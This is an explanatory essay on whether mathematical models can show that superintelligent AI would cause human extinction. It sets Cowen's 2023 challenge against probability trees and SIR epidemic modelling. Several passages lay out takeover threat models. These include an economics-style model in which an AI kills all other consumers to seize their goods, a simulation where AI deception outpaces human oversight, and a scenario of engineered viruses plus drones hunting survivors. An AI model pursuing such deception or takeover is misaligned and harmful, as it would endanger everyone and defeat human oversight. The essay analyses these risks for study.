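# Can a mathematical model show how superintelligent AI would cause human extinction?

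## The demand for a mathematical model of AI-caused extinction

A number of AI researchers believe that a future AI system, more capable than people and pursuing goals nobody meant to give it, could kill everyone. They have argued this mostly in prose, through essays, books, scenarios and thought experiments. In May 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen, of George Mason University, said on the podcast EconTalk that he had asked well-informed people for an "actual mathematical model of this process of how the world is supposed to end". He said that after some twenty years of serious discussion, "there isn't a single model done". A forum post, *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk*, relayed his remarks to the people he was addressing.

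Cowen compared AI risk with COVID and climate change. He pointed out that anyone can look at many models of those two, decide whether they like them, and check them against data. That is a high bar for a model of extinction, because nobody can observe human extinction and then revise the equations, whereas during an outbreak people can measure the contact and infection rates that drive an epidemic model. Cowen also had a political reason for asking. According to the episode description he shared in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (Cowen 2023), he argues that people worried about AI are too ready to restrict freedom and empower the state over a risk that is far from certain.

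### What people offered him

Taken literally, the claim that no model existed was wrong, or at least depended on a strict definition of "model". Eleven months earlier, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) had mapped the main hypotheses and disagreements about catastrophic AI risk and linked them in software that accepts probability estimates. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith had broken the argument into a chain of conditions and given each a probability. There were also growth models of an automated economy, but they stop at the economic transformation and don't include human deaths.

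Joe Brenton opened a market on Manifold, a site where users bet on future events, asking whether Cowen would agree by 15 October 2023 that someone had developed an actual mathematical model. It would resolve to "yes" only if Cowen said so in public, so the price depended at least as much on his willingness to concede as on the quality of any model. When members of the MTAIR project published a fuller probability model that August, Brenton suggested it might settle the bet. Samuel Dylan Martin, a co-author, thought the model plausibly did describe how the world is supposed to end, because it consists of causal steps, each conditional on the one before.

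A reader of the forum post tried a simulation instead. In it, the alignment of AI systems (how well their behaviour fits what people intended) improves at first, then collapses once the systems become better at deceiving people than people are at overseeing them. The reader thought it far too simple to count as strong evidence, sent it to Cowen, and reported that he agreed it was "cool, but not actual evidence". That seems right, because until someone measures deception and oversight in real systems on a common scale, the builder of such a simulation has to choose when one overtakes the other.

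According to *A basic economics style model of AI existential risk*, which eventually answered Cowen with an economics-style model, people who worried about AI mostly ignored him. They thought the conceptual case was straightforward enough without equations, doubted that he was open to persuasion, and suspected that such a model has enough free choices to yield any answer. The last reason is the serious one, and it applies to every model proposed since.

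### What the words mean

A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, including planning. The psychologist Steven Pinker objects to this way of speaking, arguing that intelligence is not a quantity that one can extrapolate from animals through people to machines. In his view, any intelligent system solves some problems well and others badly, and it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2026) replies that he needs only the ordinary sense of "intelligence". In that sense, he says, GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, later systems will be more intelligent still, and at some point they will surpass people. He adds that the AI systems best at translation also tend to be the best at sonnets and political forecasting, much as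 human abilities correlate.

Only part of this dispute matters to a modeller. The argument for extinction needs a system that plans better than humans in the contests that matter, and Alexander's ordinary sense of intelligence is enough to make such a system conceivable. But Pinker's point about experiments still applies. A model that represents intelligence as a single number, and makes scientific discovery and industrial output rise in step with it, assumes that waiting for experiments never slows either of them.

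A misaligned AI is one whose goals differ from those its makers intended. It need not hate humans or have any feelings.

Extinction means that no living humans remain. It differs from the collapse of civilisation, which people could survive, and from disempowerment, in which humans survive but permanently lose control over the course of events. Public estimates often mix these outcomes. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* lists Geoffrey Hinton's 10–20% chance that AI causes human extinction beside a 25% chance, from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, that things go "really, really badly", although these are probabilities of different events. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and has now joined its board, is more careful in the same article. He expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently without better alignment, and says that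 if this happens, "most people could die". Permanent loss of control and the death of most people are both distinct from extinction, so a model that shows only permanent loss of control does not show extinction.

### What a model could show

The verb in "show that AI would cause extinction" is as ambiguous as the nouns. A model might show that extinction is possible, meaning that at least one coherent course of events leads to it. It might show that extinction follows from stated premises. Or it might show that extinction is likely, which requires evidence that the premises hold, or a probability for each. Cowen's insistence on data concerns likelihood, but many of the replies to him addressed either possibility or what follows from stated premises.

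Four kinds of model come up in this debate, and they are good for different things.

A theorem shows what follows from its premises but doesn't establish that they are true. *A basic economics style model of AI existential risk* starts from a textbook exchange economy, in which consumers trade fixed stocks of goods at market prices. It makes one consumer a superintelligent AI and lets it choose, before trading opens, to kill all the others and take what they own. Suppose the AI owns goods worth 10 out of a total of 100. It can trade them for other goods worth 10, or kill the other consumers and have all 100. Because the AI in the model always prefers more of every good and loses nothing by killing, killing everyone is never worse for it than trading. The post concedes that adding this option "feels almost like cheating". The model is meant to make sceptics say which premise they reject. They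 could dispute that the AI has the power to kill, that it wants goods without limit, or that the dead would have produced nothing it could use. The post ends by asking those who think the risk is minimal to meet Cowen's demand themselves and present their own models.

A mechanistic simulation represents causes and computes their effects over time, as the reader's small program did. It can show that an outcome is possible under its rules and how the outcome depends on those rules. Its results are conditional projections of what would happen if certain inputs held. They become evidence about likelihood only when someone has measured those inputs and checked the rules against real events.

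A statistical model fits a pattern to past cases and extends it, with no account of causes. It speaks directly to likelihood, but it needs cases, and human extinction has none. What remains is to borrow from something similar, and the borrowing decides the answer. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023), Alexander sets two candidates side by side. About a hundred major inventions since the beginning of agriculture have failed to kill humanity. On the other hand, he says, about a dozen times a more intelligent species has succeeded an older one in the human lineage, and each time the successor wiped out its predecessor. (He offers this as a debating move, and it is rough palaeontology.) Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate the chance of an event after *s* occurrences in *n* trials, gives

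(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

The same formula gives 1/102, or about 1%, for the inventions and 13/14, or about 93%, for the species. The results differ only because they depend on what sort of thing we decide a superintelligence is.

The fourth kind, a probability tree, splits the path to an outcome into steps and multiplies the probability of each step given the earlier ones. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, the MTAIR model that Brenton had in mind, uses Carlsmith's chain. Capable planning systems must be feasible, and people must have strong incentives to build them. Safe versions must be much harder to build than superficially useful ones that seek power, and people must deploy the dangerous ones anyway. Those systems must then be able to cause a global catastrophe, the human response must fail to stop a takeover, and the takeover must destroy or severely curtail humanity's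 potential. A tree can estimate likelihood, but only by combining judgements that someone has already made. Six steps at 80% each give 26%, and six at 60% give under 5%. The estimates of Carlsmith's reviewers give a median result of 9.15%, while one illustrative set of inputs in the same software gives 0.37%. The last step also covers more than extinction, since severe curtailment would include permanent disempowerment.

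### Whether a missing model is a reason for calm

In an early reply to Cowen, one critic imagined applying his standard ten million years ago. In the example, someone claims that the descendants of African apes might one day threaten the descendants of ground sloths, and a sceptic asks for a model tested against data. The apes and sloths lived on different continents, and a sloth would have won a fight between them. There was no trend of rising sloth deaths to extrapolate. Anyone making the case would have had to speculate about inventions such as weapons, which would have sounded like storytelling to the sceptic.

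This argument counters anyone who treats the lack of a model as evidence of safety, but it does much less to establish danger. We pick the apes and the sloths because we know what happened to them, and an observer ten million years ago could have told equally speculative stories about thousands of other pairs of animals that never harmed each other. The example also supports Cowen a little more than it first appears to, since researchers today do simulate prehistoric extinctions using hunting rates and birth rates, though the imagined observer had no way to know which equations would matter.

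Alexander had replied to Cowen before the podcast, in response to an essay Cowen published in March 2023 on his blog Marginal Revolution. The Free Press, an online publication, reprinted the essay as *There Is No Turning Back on AI*. Cowen argued from radical uncertainty. He wrote that nobody at the start of printing or of fossil fuels foresaw what those would bring, and that nobody can foresee what AI will bring either, so we should go ahead with it. Alexander called this reasoning the safe uncertainty fallacy, which concludes that things will be fine because we have no idea what will happen. If astronomers saw an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth, he argued, the situation would be extremely uncertain, but no one would conclude from this that the ship was harmless.

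Alexander then looked for a better argument inside Cowen's. One possibility is that the base rate for things that kill humanity is very low, but this returns to the question of whether to compare AI with past inventions or with species. Another is that extinction is one possible future among a hundred and so deserves 1%. But anyone can lower that figure by inventing more scenarios about the starship, and the scenarios are not equally likely or equally specific. A third is that a danger counts as zero until someone proves it. Alexander compares this with early 2020, when doctors reassured the public that there was no evidence of the coronavirus passing between humans, though nobody had yet studied whether it did.

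Alexander's own estimate at the time was a 33% chance of extinction, and he complained that Cowen had given no number, only the phrase "distant possibility". Alexander is right that ignorance does not favor safety. He is less convincing when he says that total uncertainty about a statement should mean a probability of 50%. AI could kill everyone, leave humans in charge, or leave them alive and powerless. Whether each outcome happens is a yes-or-no question, but only one of the three can happen, so they cannot all have a probability of 50%. This is the same problem with counting scenarios that he had just found in Cowen's argument.

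Apart from the fallacy, Cowen argued on EconTalk that the worriers write very long pieces that pile argument on argument, whereas a model would make their assumptions visible. "Let us see their assumptions and let's talk about those," he said. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* gives an example that supports him. Environmental groups, oil companies, fishermen and government agencies had argued for decades over how to decommission the oil platforms off Santa Barbara. A shared model focused the argument on particular assumptions and options, and 20 of the 22 organisations involved ended up backing the same plan.

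In his March essay, Cowen also warned that a story of destruction is easier to tell than one in which everything holds together, because destroying is easier than creating, and that people get gloomier the longer they reason from a blank slate. A scenario that Pinker (2026) ridicules in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* illustrates Cowen's point. In one ending of AI 2027, a forecast that Alexander co-wrote, a superintelligent AI releases a dozen biological weapons in mid-2030, triggers them with a chemical spray once almost everyone is carrying them, and sends drones after the people in bunkers and submarines. Yet if the weapons killed 99.9% of 8.3 billion people, more than eight million would still be alive, and extinction would depend entirely on the drones killing them. To check whether the drones could do that, a reader needs to know how many survivors there are, how well they have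 hidden, and how fast the drones find them.

Cowen's two demands do conflict. If no one can foresee the effects of AI, then no model can predict them, and asking for one looks like setting a test that nobody can pass. One commenter on the forum post agreed with the essay over the podcast and called any mathematical modelling at this stage a "pretense of knowledge", echoing the economist Friedrich Hayek, whom Cowen had invoked in March. Asking less of the model would probably resolve the conflict. A conditional projection requires modellers to write down their assumptions, which they can do without foreseeing the effects of AI, and written assumptions were the more reasonable half of what Cowen wanted.

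### Why the question came back in 2026

For three years the exchange stayed mostly on blogs and forums. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned with a post accusing the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". It drew over 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly backed him and put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. He also said the company still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Axios noted that people inside a laboratory can use such a figure as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, while everyone else hears it as they would a one-in-ten chance of a plane crash. To know which meaning Hubinger intended, readers would need to know what he thinks must happen before extinction and how likely he thinks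 each step is.

Sceptics renewed the old demand within days. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, starts from a formula familiar in the study of disasters, in which risk is the product of a hazard, the value exposed to it, and the vulnerability of what is exposed:

*R* = *H* × *E* × *V*.

Benthall finds that those who warn about AI have left every term vague. If the threat is an engineered virus, the direct hazard is the virus, and AI matters because it makes the virus cheaper to develop or brings it sooner. Whether such a virus is feasible is a question for biologists. Benthall has a point, and it means a model of AI cannot show how extinction would happen without drawing on other sciences. His argument that someone might invent the virus a little later anyway applies better to human misuse than to an AI that picks its own means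 and can try another if one fails.

The formula cannot distinguish a chance of extinction from a certain but smaller loss of life. If we count only people now alive, a 10% chance of killing all 8.3 billion gives an expected loss of 830 million, and so does the certainty of killing one person in ten. A model of extinction has to distinguish these cases, so it must include the probability that no one survives.

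Cowen had moved on to asking people worried about AI for predictions that one could invest in. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, replied that the investment advice he had received from such people was mostly bullish, such as to buy Nvidia, and that it had paid off. Someone who expects AI to become very powerful and then very dangerous has good reason to hold the shares until then, and could not collect on a bet that everyone dies. Market prices therefore reflect expectations about AI's capability much more than expectations about extinction. Cowen hardly disagrees with the worriers about capability anyway. The Cato Institute's *AI Must We Act Now* discusses a 2026 statement, signed by Cowen and hundreds of others, that AI may become radically more powerful over the next ten years.

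Mathematician Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto won the Fields Medal in July 2026 and immediately announced that he was turning to AI safety. In September he launched the Mathematical AI Safety Institute. *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute* (Hemmadi, 2026) reports that the institute wants "precise, robust, and reusable methods" for quantifying the risks. It has an initial US$10 million from the funder Coefficient Giving and plans to bring up to 30 mathematics faculty to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester. The first full research semester begins in January 2027, according to Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*. Tsimerman told the magazine that "we don't have the right ideas yet" for a safe superintelligence, and that mathematicians are comfortable working without the answers. The institute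 will publish through lecture notes and blogs, skipping peer review when speed requires it, so its work may not be what Cowen had in mind when he invited people worried about AI to "join the discourse of science".

Tsimerman and Andrew Critch had already written a paper in 2025 that classifies the ways AI might kill everyone and gives an example scenario for each class. The classification is relevant to whether extinction is possible, and it gives a modeller a list of routes to cover, but it doesn't include rates or probabilities for any of them.

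Timothy Gowers, himself a Fields medallist, says he joined the institute's scientific advisory panel because he does not know how worried he ought to be. Until recently, climate change was his "anxiety of choice", he writes in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026), published in October. He describes the debate as layers of objection and rejoinder, and admits that his own doubts had mostly come from the first layer, where the answers are already well known. He justifies the effort by calculating that if mathematicians can reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million. This is correct if he means a tenth of a percentage point, say from 10% to 9.9%. If he means a thousandth of the existing risk, the result depends on the size of that risk, which mathematics has not yet established. The figure would be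 about 830,000 lives at Hubinger's 10%, and about eight at a risk of one in a million.

### What a full model has to assume

Anyone who sets out to supply that number, or to judge someone else's, has to settle at least these matters, in roughly this order:

1. How to represent an opponent that plans better than the person writing the equations.
2. What the AI wants, how far into the future it cares, and whether other agents stand in its way.
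3. What it gains or loses by leaving humans alive once it has the power to choose.
4. By what physical means control over the world turns into the death of everyone, including the most isolated and best prepared.
5. How fast AI capability, machinery and human countermeasures grow relative to one another.
6. How probable each step is given the ones before it, and how wide the error range is on the result.
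7. Which observations, made while people are still around to make them, would count against the model.

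## What epidemic models assume and what their error bars cover

The COVID models that Cowen cited for comparison developed from early twentieth-century work. Neil Ferguson, who directed Imperial College London's COVID modelling, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that today's much larger models still contain the same core concepts. The simplest model has three equations, and anyone with a calculator can work out how many infections it predicts.

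### The SIR model

The SIR model sorts a population into people who can still catch a disease (susceptible), people who have it and can pass it on (infected), and people who have had it and are immune (recovered). Let *s*, *i* and *r* be the three shares, which always add up to 1. Britton (2009), in *Stochastic epidemic models*, writes the model as

*s*′ = −*λsi*

*i*′ = *λsi* − *γi*

*r*′ = *γi*

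where the prime means the rate of change over time, *λ* is the rate at which an infected person has contacts close enough to pass on the disease, and *γ* is the rate of recovery. The product *si* appears because an infection takes a meeting between a susceptible person and an infected one, and in a population that mixes evenly the number of such meetings is proportional to both shares. Even mixing is the boldest assumption here. The model also assumes that recovered people stay immune and that nobody is born, arrives or leaves during the epidemic. It has no separate group for the dead, so to get deaths a modeller multiplies the number of infections by the fraction that kill.

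An infected person stays infectious for 1/*γ* days on average. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, that person infects an average of *λ*/*γ* others, a ratio epidemiologists call the basic reproduction number, or R0. With 0.3 infectious contacts a day and five days of infectiousness, R0 is 1.5. An epidemic grows if R0 is above 1 and fades if it is below.

As the disease spreads, more of an infected person's contacts have already had it. The number of infected people stops growing when *s* has fallen to 1/R0, the point of herd immunity. At an R0 of 2.4, 58% of people have caught the disease by then. A formula in *Daily Profile of COVID-19 Infections in Germany, throughout the Pandemic* (2025) implies that 22% of the population is still infected at that moment. Those people go on to infect others, though fewer than one each on average, so the total who have caught the disease rises past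 58%.

To find where it ends, divide the first equation by the third. Time drops out and leaves d*s*/d*r* = −R0·*s*, which means that *s* = exp(−R0·*r*) if almost everyone was susceptible at the start. When the epidemic is over, nobody is infected. So if *z* is the share of people who ever caught the disease, *r* equals *z* and *s* equals 1 − *z*, which gives the final-size relation:

1 − *z* = exp(−R0·*z*).

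Diekmann, Inaba and Thieme (2025), in *Mathematical epidemiology of infectious diseases*, read the equation 1 − *z* = exp(−R0·*z*) as a consistency condition. If a share *z* of the population catches the disease, the left side is the share who escape and the right side is one person's chance of escaping. In a large population the two must be equal. The equation can't be solved for *z* with ordinary algebra, but one can guess a value, calculate 1 − exp(−R0·*z*), and use the result as the next guess. At an R0 of 1.5, a first guess of 0.50 gives 0.53, then 0.55, and eventually 0.583, so about 58% of people catch the disease. At an R0 of 2.4, about 88% do.

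| R0 | Share infected by the end | Share who escape | Number who escape, out of 8.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 58% | 42% | 3.5 billion |
| 2 | 80% | 20% | 1.7 billion |
| 2.4 | 88% | 12% | 1.0 billion |
| 3 | 94% | 6% | 490 million |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.7% | 58 million |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.005% | 380,000 |

The basic model always leaves some people uninfected, because an exponential never reaches zero. According to *Exact and approximate analytic solutions in the SIR epidemic model* (2020), virtually the whole population catches the disease once R0 is above 5. That is accurate enough for most purposes, but at an R0 of 5 the model still leaves 58 million people worldwide uninfected, which matters when the question is extinction. R0 would have to reach about 23 before the expected number of people who escape infection fell below one, and even then not everyone who caught the disease would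 necessarily die of it.

The final-size relation holds more widely than the three equations behind it. Diekmann and colleagues complain that people remember the 1927 paper by W. O. Kermack and A. G. McKendrick only for the SIR model, when it introduced a much more general model in which infectiousness can rise and fall after infection in any pattern. The relation also holds in the general model, so a modeller can calculate the total number of infections without knowing the exact course of the illness, but it assumes that everyone faces the same risk of infection.

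The equations also leave out chance. Britton points out that an outbreak starting from one case can die out by chance even when R0 is above 1. If an infected person is equally likely to recover at any moment, the outbreak dies out this way with probability 1/R0, or 42% at an R0 of 2.4. Once thousands of people are infected, chance has little effect on the total.

### Report 9

On 16 March 2020, when the world had 6,470 confirmed COVID deaths, *Report 9* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020) projected about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States if nobody took any action against the virus. The team had adapted a simulation, now known as CovidSim, that they had built years earlier for pandemic influenza. CovidSim simulates individual people, whereas the SIR model only tracks three shares of the population. The team used census data, school class sizes and commuting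 distances to place the simulated people in households, schools and workplaces, and infection passed between them through contact.

The team based its R0 of 2.4 on the growth of the epidemic in Wuhan, and also tried values from 2.0 to 2.6. It based its fatality rate of 0.9% of infections on Chinese cases, adjusted for the ages of the British population. With these inputs, 81% of people in both countries caught the virus in the simulation. Multiplying 81% of about 65 million people by 0.9% gives roughly 474,000 deaths, close to the simulated British toll. The two figures need not match exactly, because the simulation works by age group.

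The half-million projection assumed that nobody would isolate, no government would act, and people would carry on as usual as deaths rose. The team called this unlikely, and said it was highly likely that people would change their behaviour considerably even without orders. The same report projected between 85,000 and 98,000 British deaths over two years, at an R0 of 2.4, if cases were isolated, their households were quarantined and everyone reduced contacts. The figure depended on how many intensive-care cases it took to trigger the restrictions. Closing schools and universities as well lowered the range to between 8,700 and 39,000.

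The assumed policy affected projected deaths much more than the uncertainty in R0 did. With no measures in place, raising R0 from 2.0 to 2.6 increased projected deaths by about a third, from 410,000 to 550,000. With R0 held at 2.4, going from no measures to the strictest policy cut projected deaths by a factor of nearly sixty.

Ferguson later explained the distinction to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry. Modellers use scenarios to answer "what if" questions, such as how many patients will need intensive care if the government brings in new restrictions next month. A forecast is an answer to a "what will" question, such as how many cases there will be in a week, and epidemiologists usually attempt one only a few weeks ahead. *Chapter 5* of an official technical report on the pandemic in Britain, which covers modelling, says that people often mistook the scenarios for predictions. Early on, officials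 worded their requests as if modellers could predict the future.

By the end of 2023 the UK's official count of deaths involving COVID had passed 235,000, according to The Week's *UK’s COVID lockdown delay led to 23 000 excess deaths inquiry concludes* (2025). That is less than half of the projected 510,000, but it does not show that the projection was too high, because the condition attached to the projection never held. The recorded deaths occurred over almost four years that included lockdowns, vaccines and new variants. No death count could have tested the projection directly, but people could test its inputs, such as how fast infections were growing, how many of them were fatal and who met whom.

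### How far uncertain inputs spread the answer

*CovidSim Report 9*, by Ferguson, Nedjati Gilani and Laydon, provides the files needed to reproduce the tables in the report. A team of computational scientists from outside Imperial then examined how sensitive the program was to its inputs. The program had 940 inputs, and many, including numerous vaccination settings, were irrelevant to COVID in early 2020. With advice from the Imperial group, the outside team varied 60 inputs and kept 19 for the main analysis. It then ran the program 3,000 times for each of two lockdown scenarios, drawing values for the 19 inputs from plausible ranges.

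Three inputs accounted for about half of the variation in total deaths in one scenario and two-thirds in the other: the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious, how much social distancing reduces contacts, and the delay before case isolation starts. The last two depend on what people do, so no laboratory could have measured them in advance.

The team measured spread by dividing the standard deviation by the average. This ratio was about 20% for the inputs, but for the predicted deaths it was 61% in the stricter scenario and 39% in the looser one, so the program amplified the uncertainty by factors of about three and two respectively. Such amplification is unsurprising when growth is exponential. In a later statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, Ferguson put the doubling time in mid-March 2020 at between 3.7 and 4.2 days, which he said lay within the range that *Report 9* had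 explored. Those two doubling times differ by about 13%, but after eight weeks of unchecked growth the faster epidemic would be three and a half times as large.

*Report 9* gave a single figure of 8,700 deaths for the stricter scenario. The average across the outside team's runs was almost double that, and some runs were five or six times higher. The single figure gave readers no indication that the same program could produce such numbers from equally defensible inputs.

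The ranges were wide, but they did not include the number of deaths that Britain went on to record. In both scenarios the simulated epidemic took off too slowly, and the team concluded that the real one must have begun earlier than *Report 9* assumed. The mismatch shows that varying 19 inputs across every plausible value can still produce a range that misses the true figure. It is not a failed forecast, because Ferguson's group had never claimed that those settings would match the coming months.

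### What an error bar covers

A model's output depends on its input numbers, its equations and the scenario it simulates. An error range usually comes from varying the numbers while holding the equations and scenario fixed, so it reflects uncertainty about the numbers, which is called parameter uncertainty. If the model includes chance, as CovidSim does, the modeller can also repeat the run with different random draws, so that the range includes variation due to chance. The range does not cover uncertainty about anything the modeller held fixed.

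Suppose we use the SIR model and know only that R0 lies between 2.0 and 2.6. The final-size relation then gives an error bar of 80% to 90% for the share of people who catch the disease. If people respond to reported deaths by cutting their contacts by three-eighths from early on, an R0 of 2.4 becomes an effective 1.5, and 58% catch the disease. This is far below the error bar, even though our estimate of R0 was right, because the model left out people's response to the deaths.

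Structural uncertainty is doubt about whether a model has the right equations or the right list of causes. *Report 9* provides a small example. With the same R0 of 2.4, 88% of people are infected in the SIR model and 81% in CovidSim, probably in part because CovidSim's simulated people keep meeting the same housemates and classmates, some of whom have already had the virus. The two models have similar structures and the difference between their results is modest, but someone who used only one of them could not have known that.

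Changes in behaviour are the worst case of structural uncertainty in epidemics, since the forecast can cause them. If a projection of half a million deaths persuades people to stay at home, the deaths don't happen, and the projection looks more wrong the more effective it was as a warning. A modeller can add this reaction to the equations by letting *λ* fall as deaths rise, but then has to know how strongly people react and for how long. *Chapter 5* says that behaviour and government policy heavily influence each other, and that fitting behaviour to data can be incredibly difficult because it keeps changing.

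Modellers can partly address this by combining the results of several models with different structures. The combined range of predictions then covers some of the disagreement between modellers, but it can't cover the effect of a cause that they have all missed.

### Forecasts checked against deaths

The largest trial of this remedy began in the United States in April 2020, when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst set up a repository where anyone could submit forecasts in advance. By May 2022 the repository had received more than 92 million individual predictions from 110 models, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*. Each week the organisers combined the latest submissions into a single ensemble forecast.

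In *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022) compared forecasts from 28 of these models with the weekly deaths that states later reported, over 79 weeks from April 2020 to October 2021. The forecasts included intervals, and a well-calibrated 95% interval should contain the true number 95 times in 100.

For forecasts one to four weeks ahead, the ensemble's 95% intervals contained the actual number of deaths 90% of the time, and its 50% intervals did 53% of the time, which is good performance on a new disease. Most individual models were overconfident, and the 95% intervals of the three worst contained the actual number only 31% to 34% of the time. Cramer and colleagues also included a baseline that simply repeated the latest week's deaths as its central forecast. Ten of the 28 models, counting the baseline itself,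 did no better than the baseline. The ensemble had 39% less error than the baseline.

Forecasts four weeks ahead had about 76% more error than forecasts one week ahead. Only two teams forecast 20 weeks ahead for all 50 states, and their error was 2.9 to 4 times their one-week error. The largest part of the increase came from underprediction, because the models did not allow enough for deaths rising again months later.

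The average also hides errors in the weeks that mattered most. Models tended to predict too few deaths while a wave was rising and too many while it was falling, as one would expect of a method that extends recent trends. In some waves, including those in North Dakota and Florida, the ensemble's 95% intervals contained the actual number of deaths less than 80% of the time. The organisers had asked for forecasts that allowed for every possible change in policy and behaviour, but most models made some assumption about how people would behave, and only seven of the 28 explicitly assumed that behaviour would change.

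In forecasts a few weeks ahead, models that represented transmission had no clear advantage over those that mostly extrapolated the trend, and the best performers included both kinds. But modellers need a mechanism to estimate the effects of a policy that nobody has tried, and Ferguson told the Inquiry that scenario work requires one. COVID forecasters demonstrated accuracy over a few weeks, while the long projections that influenced policy depended on assumptions about what would happen. Anyone who wants a model of AI risk that is both mechanistic and proven against data is therefore asking for two strengths that were mostly found in separate kinds of COVID modelling.

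### What the epidemic modellers had to work with

Epidemic models did have real advantages, and the case for AI risk shares only some of them.

Epidemic models start from a known mechanism, in which infected people pass a disease like COVID to susceptible people through contact. Daniel Bernoulli was already calculating the benefits of smallpox inoculation in the eighteenth century. There is no agreed mechanism by which a capable AI system would kill everyone, and the economics-style model in the previous section simply gave the AI an option to kill all the other consumers. Some steps toward that outcome do have known mechanisms. If the AI used an engineered virus, the SIR equations would apply to its spread and would predict survivors, but they don't model why an AI would release a virus or what it would do next.

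Modellers could also learn from past outbreaks, including the influenza pandemics of 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009, as well as SARS, MERS, Ebola and Zika. COVID itself was new, so the Imperial team set contact rates in schools to reproduce the infection rates among children in earlier influenza pandemics. Borrowing from another disease can mislead, and British modellers later had to change their influenza-based frameworks considerably, but it was reasonable because both diseases spread by the same mechanism. No superintelligence has ever existed, let alone taken over, so anyone modelling one has to borrow from much less similar cases, and the previous section showed how much the answer depends on which cases they choose.

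Ferguson's list of model inputs for the Inquiry includes the course of infection in a patient, the severity of the illness, the age structure of the population, surveys of who meets whom, and trials of vaccines and treatments. Researchers can measure each of these without observing a whole pandemic. Before anyone knew how the disease would behave in Britain, modellers took early estimates of severity from the cruise ship *Diamond Princess*. *Report 9* also used inputs without such data behind them. Its assumption that half of the patients in critical care would die came from clinicians' opinion, and it assumed that 70% of households would comply with isolation and 50% with quarantine.

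A model of AI would also combine measurements and guesses, but a larger share of its inputs would be guesses. People can count chips, factories and robots, test what present systems can do, and measure how often those systems deceive their overseers under test conditions. It is harder to estimate what goals a future system will have and how well people will be able to oversee a system more capable than they are, because that system doesn't exist yet and today's results may not carry over to it. These two inputs are also likely to have a large effect on the result, much as human behaviour did in CovidSim.

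The last advantage is that a virus doesn't plan. It evolves, and new variants forced modellers to revise their inputs several times, but it can't read a report and respond to it. People can, and modellers found their reactions the hardest part to predict. A model of a superintelligence would have to account for planning by both people and the AI, and the AI would be better at planning than the modeller.

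### Two ways to read the comparison

One reading is that AI risk fails the test Cowen set. In March 2020 most experts accepted the same framework and disagreed about the numbers, and new data narrowed that disagreement within weeks. With AI, experts disagree about the framework itself. A wide error range from CovidSim mostly reflects uncertainty about inputs that could be measured. A similar-looking range from an AI model covers only the uncertainty its author thought to include, and there is no record of past cases to show how much that leaves out.

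The other reading starts from how governments used epidemic models. *Report 9* influenced British policy although its key inputs were very rough. Its 95% interval for the fatality rate ran from 0.4% to 1.4%. If deaths rise in proportion, that range alone puts the projected 510,000 deaths anywhere from about 227,000 to 793,000. The advice held up anyway, because every value in the range supported it. Even under the best policy that only slowed the virus, patients would have exceeded hospitals' surge capacity at least eightfold, and the ranking of policies hardly changed with R0 or the fatality rate.

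The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) rejects the criticism that governments were wrong to impose the lockdown of 23 March 2020, and describes the advice they received as "clear and compelling". It also states that a lockdown a week earlier would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by July. That figure is also a model result. According to GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*, it came from Ferguson's own team, and the Oxford academics Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson accuse the Inquiry of presenting speculative modelling as settled fact.

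They have a point about the precision. The 23,000 figure is a model's estimate of what would have happened if England had locked down on 16 March, which nobody can observe, and the Inquiry's announcement gives it without a range. It is much safer to say that locking down earlier would have saved lives. If infections double about every four days, a country that locks down a week earlier does so with less than a third as many infections. How many lives that saves depends on how much people had already cut their contacts during that week, which is the kind of input that models handle worst.

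The second reading therefore has some merit. It suggests that for a model of AI risk, it is more useful to ask whether the same action makes sense at both ends of the error range than whether the range is narrow. A model could meet that standard even if it couldn't forecast anything.

Epidemic modellers had another safeguard, which was that they could correct their models as data came in. When Britain planned its way out of lockdown in spring 2021, nobody knew how well vaccines would block transmission or how people would behave once the rules relaxed. Both were critical in the models, so the modellers advised the government to lift each restriction based on data rather than on fixed dates. The government could lift one, wait for the hospital figures, and then consider the next. If a model had been wrong, people would have died, but the error would have shown up in the figures while there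 was still time to correct it. A model of human extinction could be corrected this way only if something measurable went wrong early enough.

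## Modelling an opponent that plans better than the modeller

To model a superintelligence the way an epidemic modeller describes how a virus spreads, someone would have to list what the AI does in each situation it might face. Nobody can write that list, because anyone who could name the AI's move in every situation could make the same moves, and would then plan as well as the AI.

### Why the AI's moves can't go into the equations

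Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, once tried to write a story about a human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it, writing, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else" (quoted in the article *Vingean uncertainty*). Vinge extended the point to forecasting in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), where he called the arrival of superhuman intelligence "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

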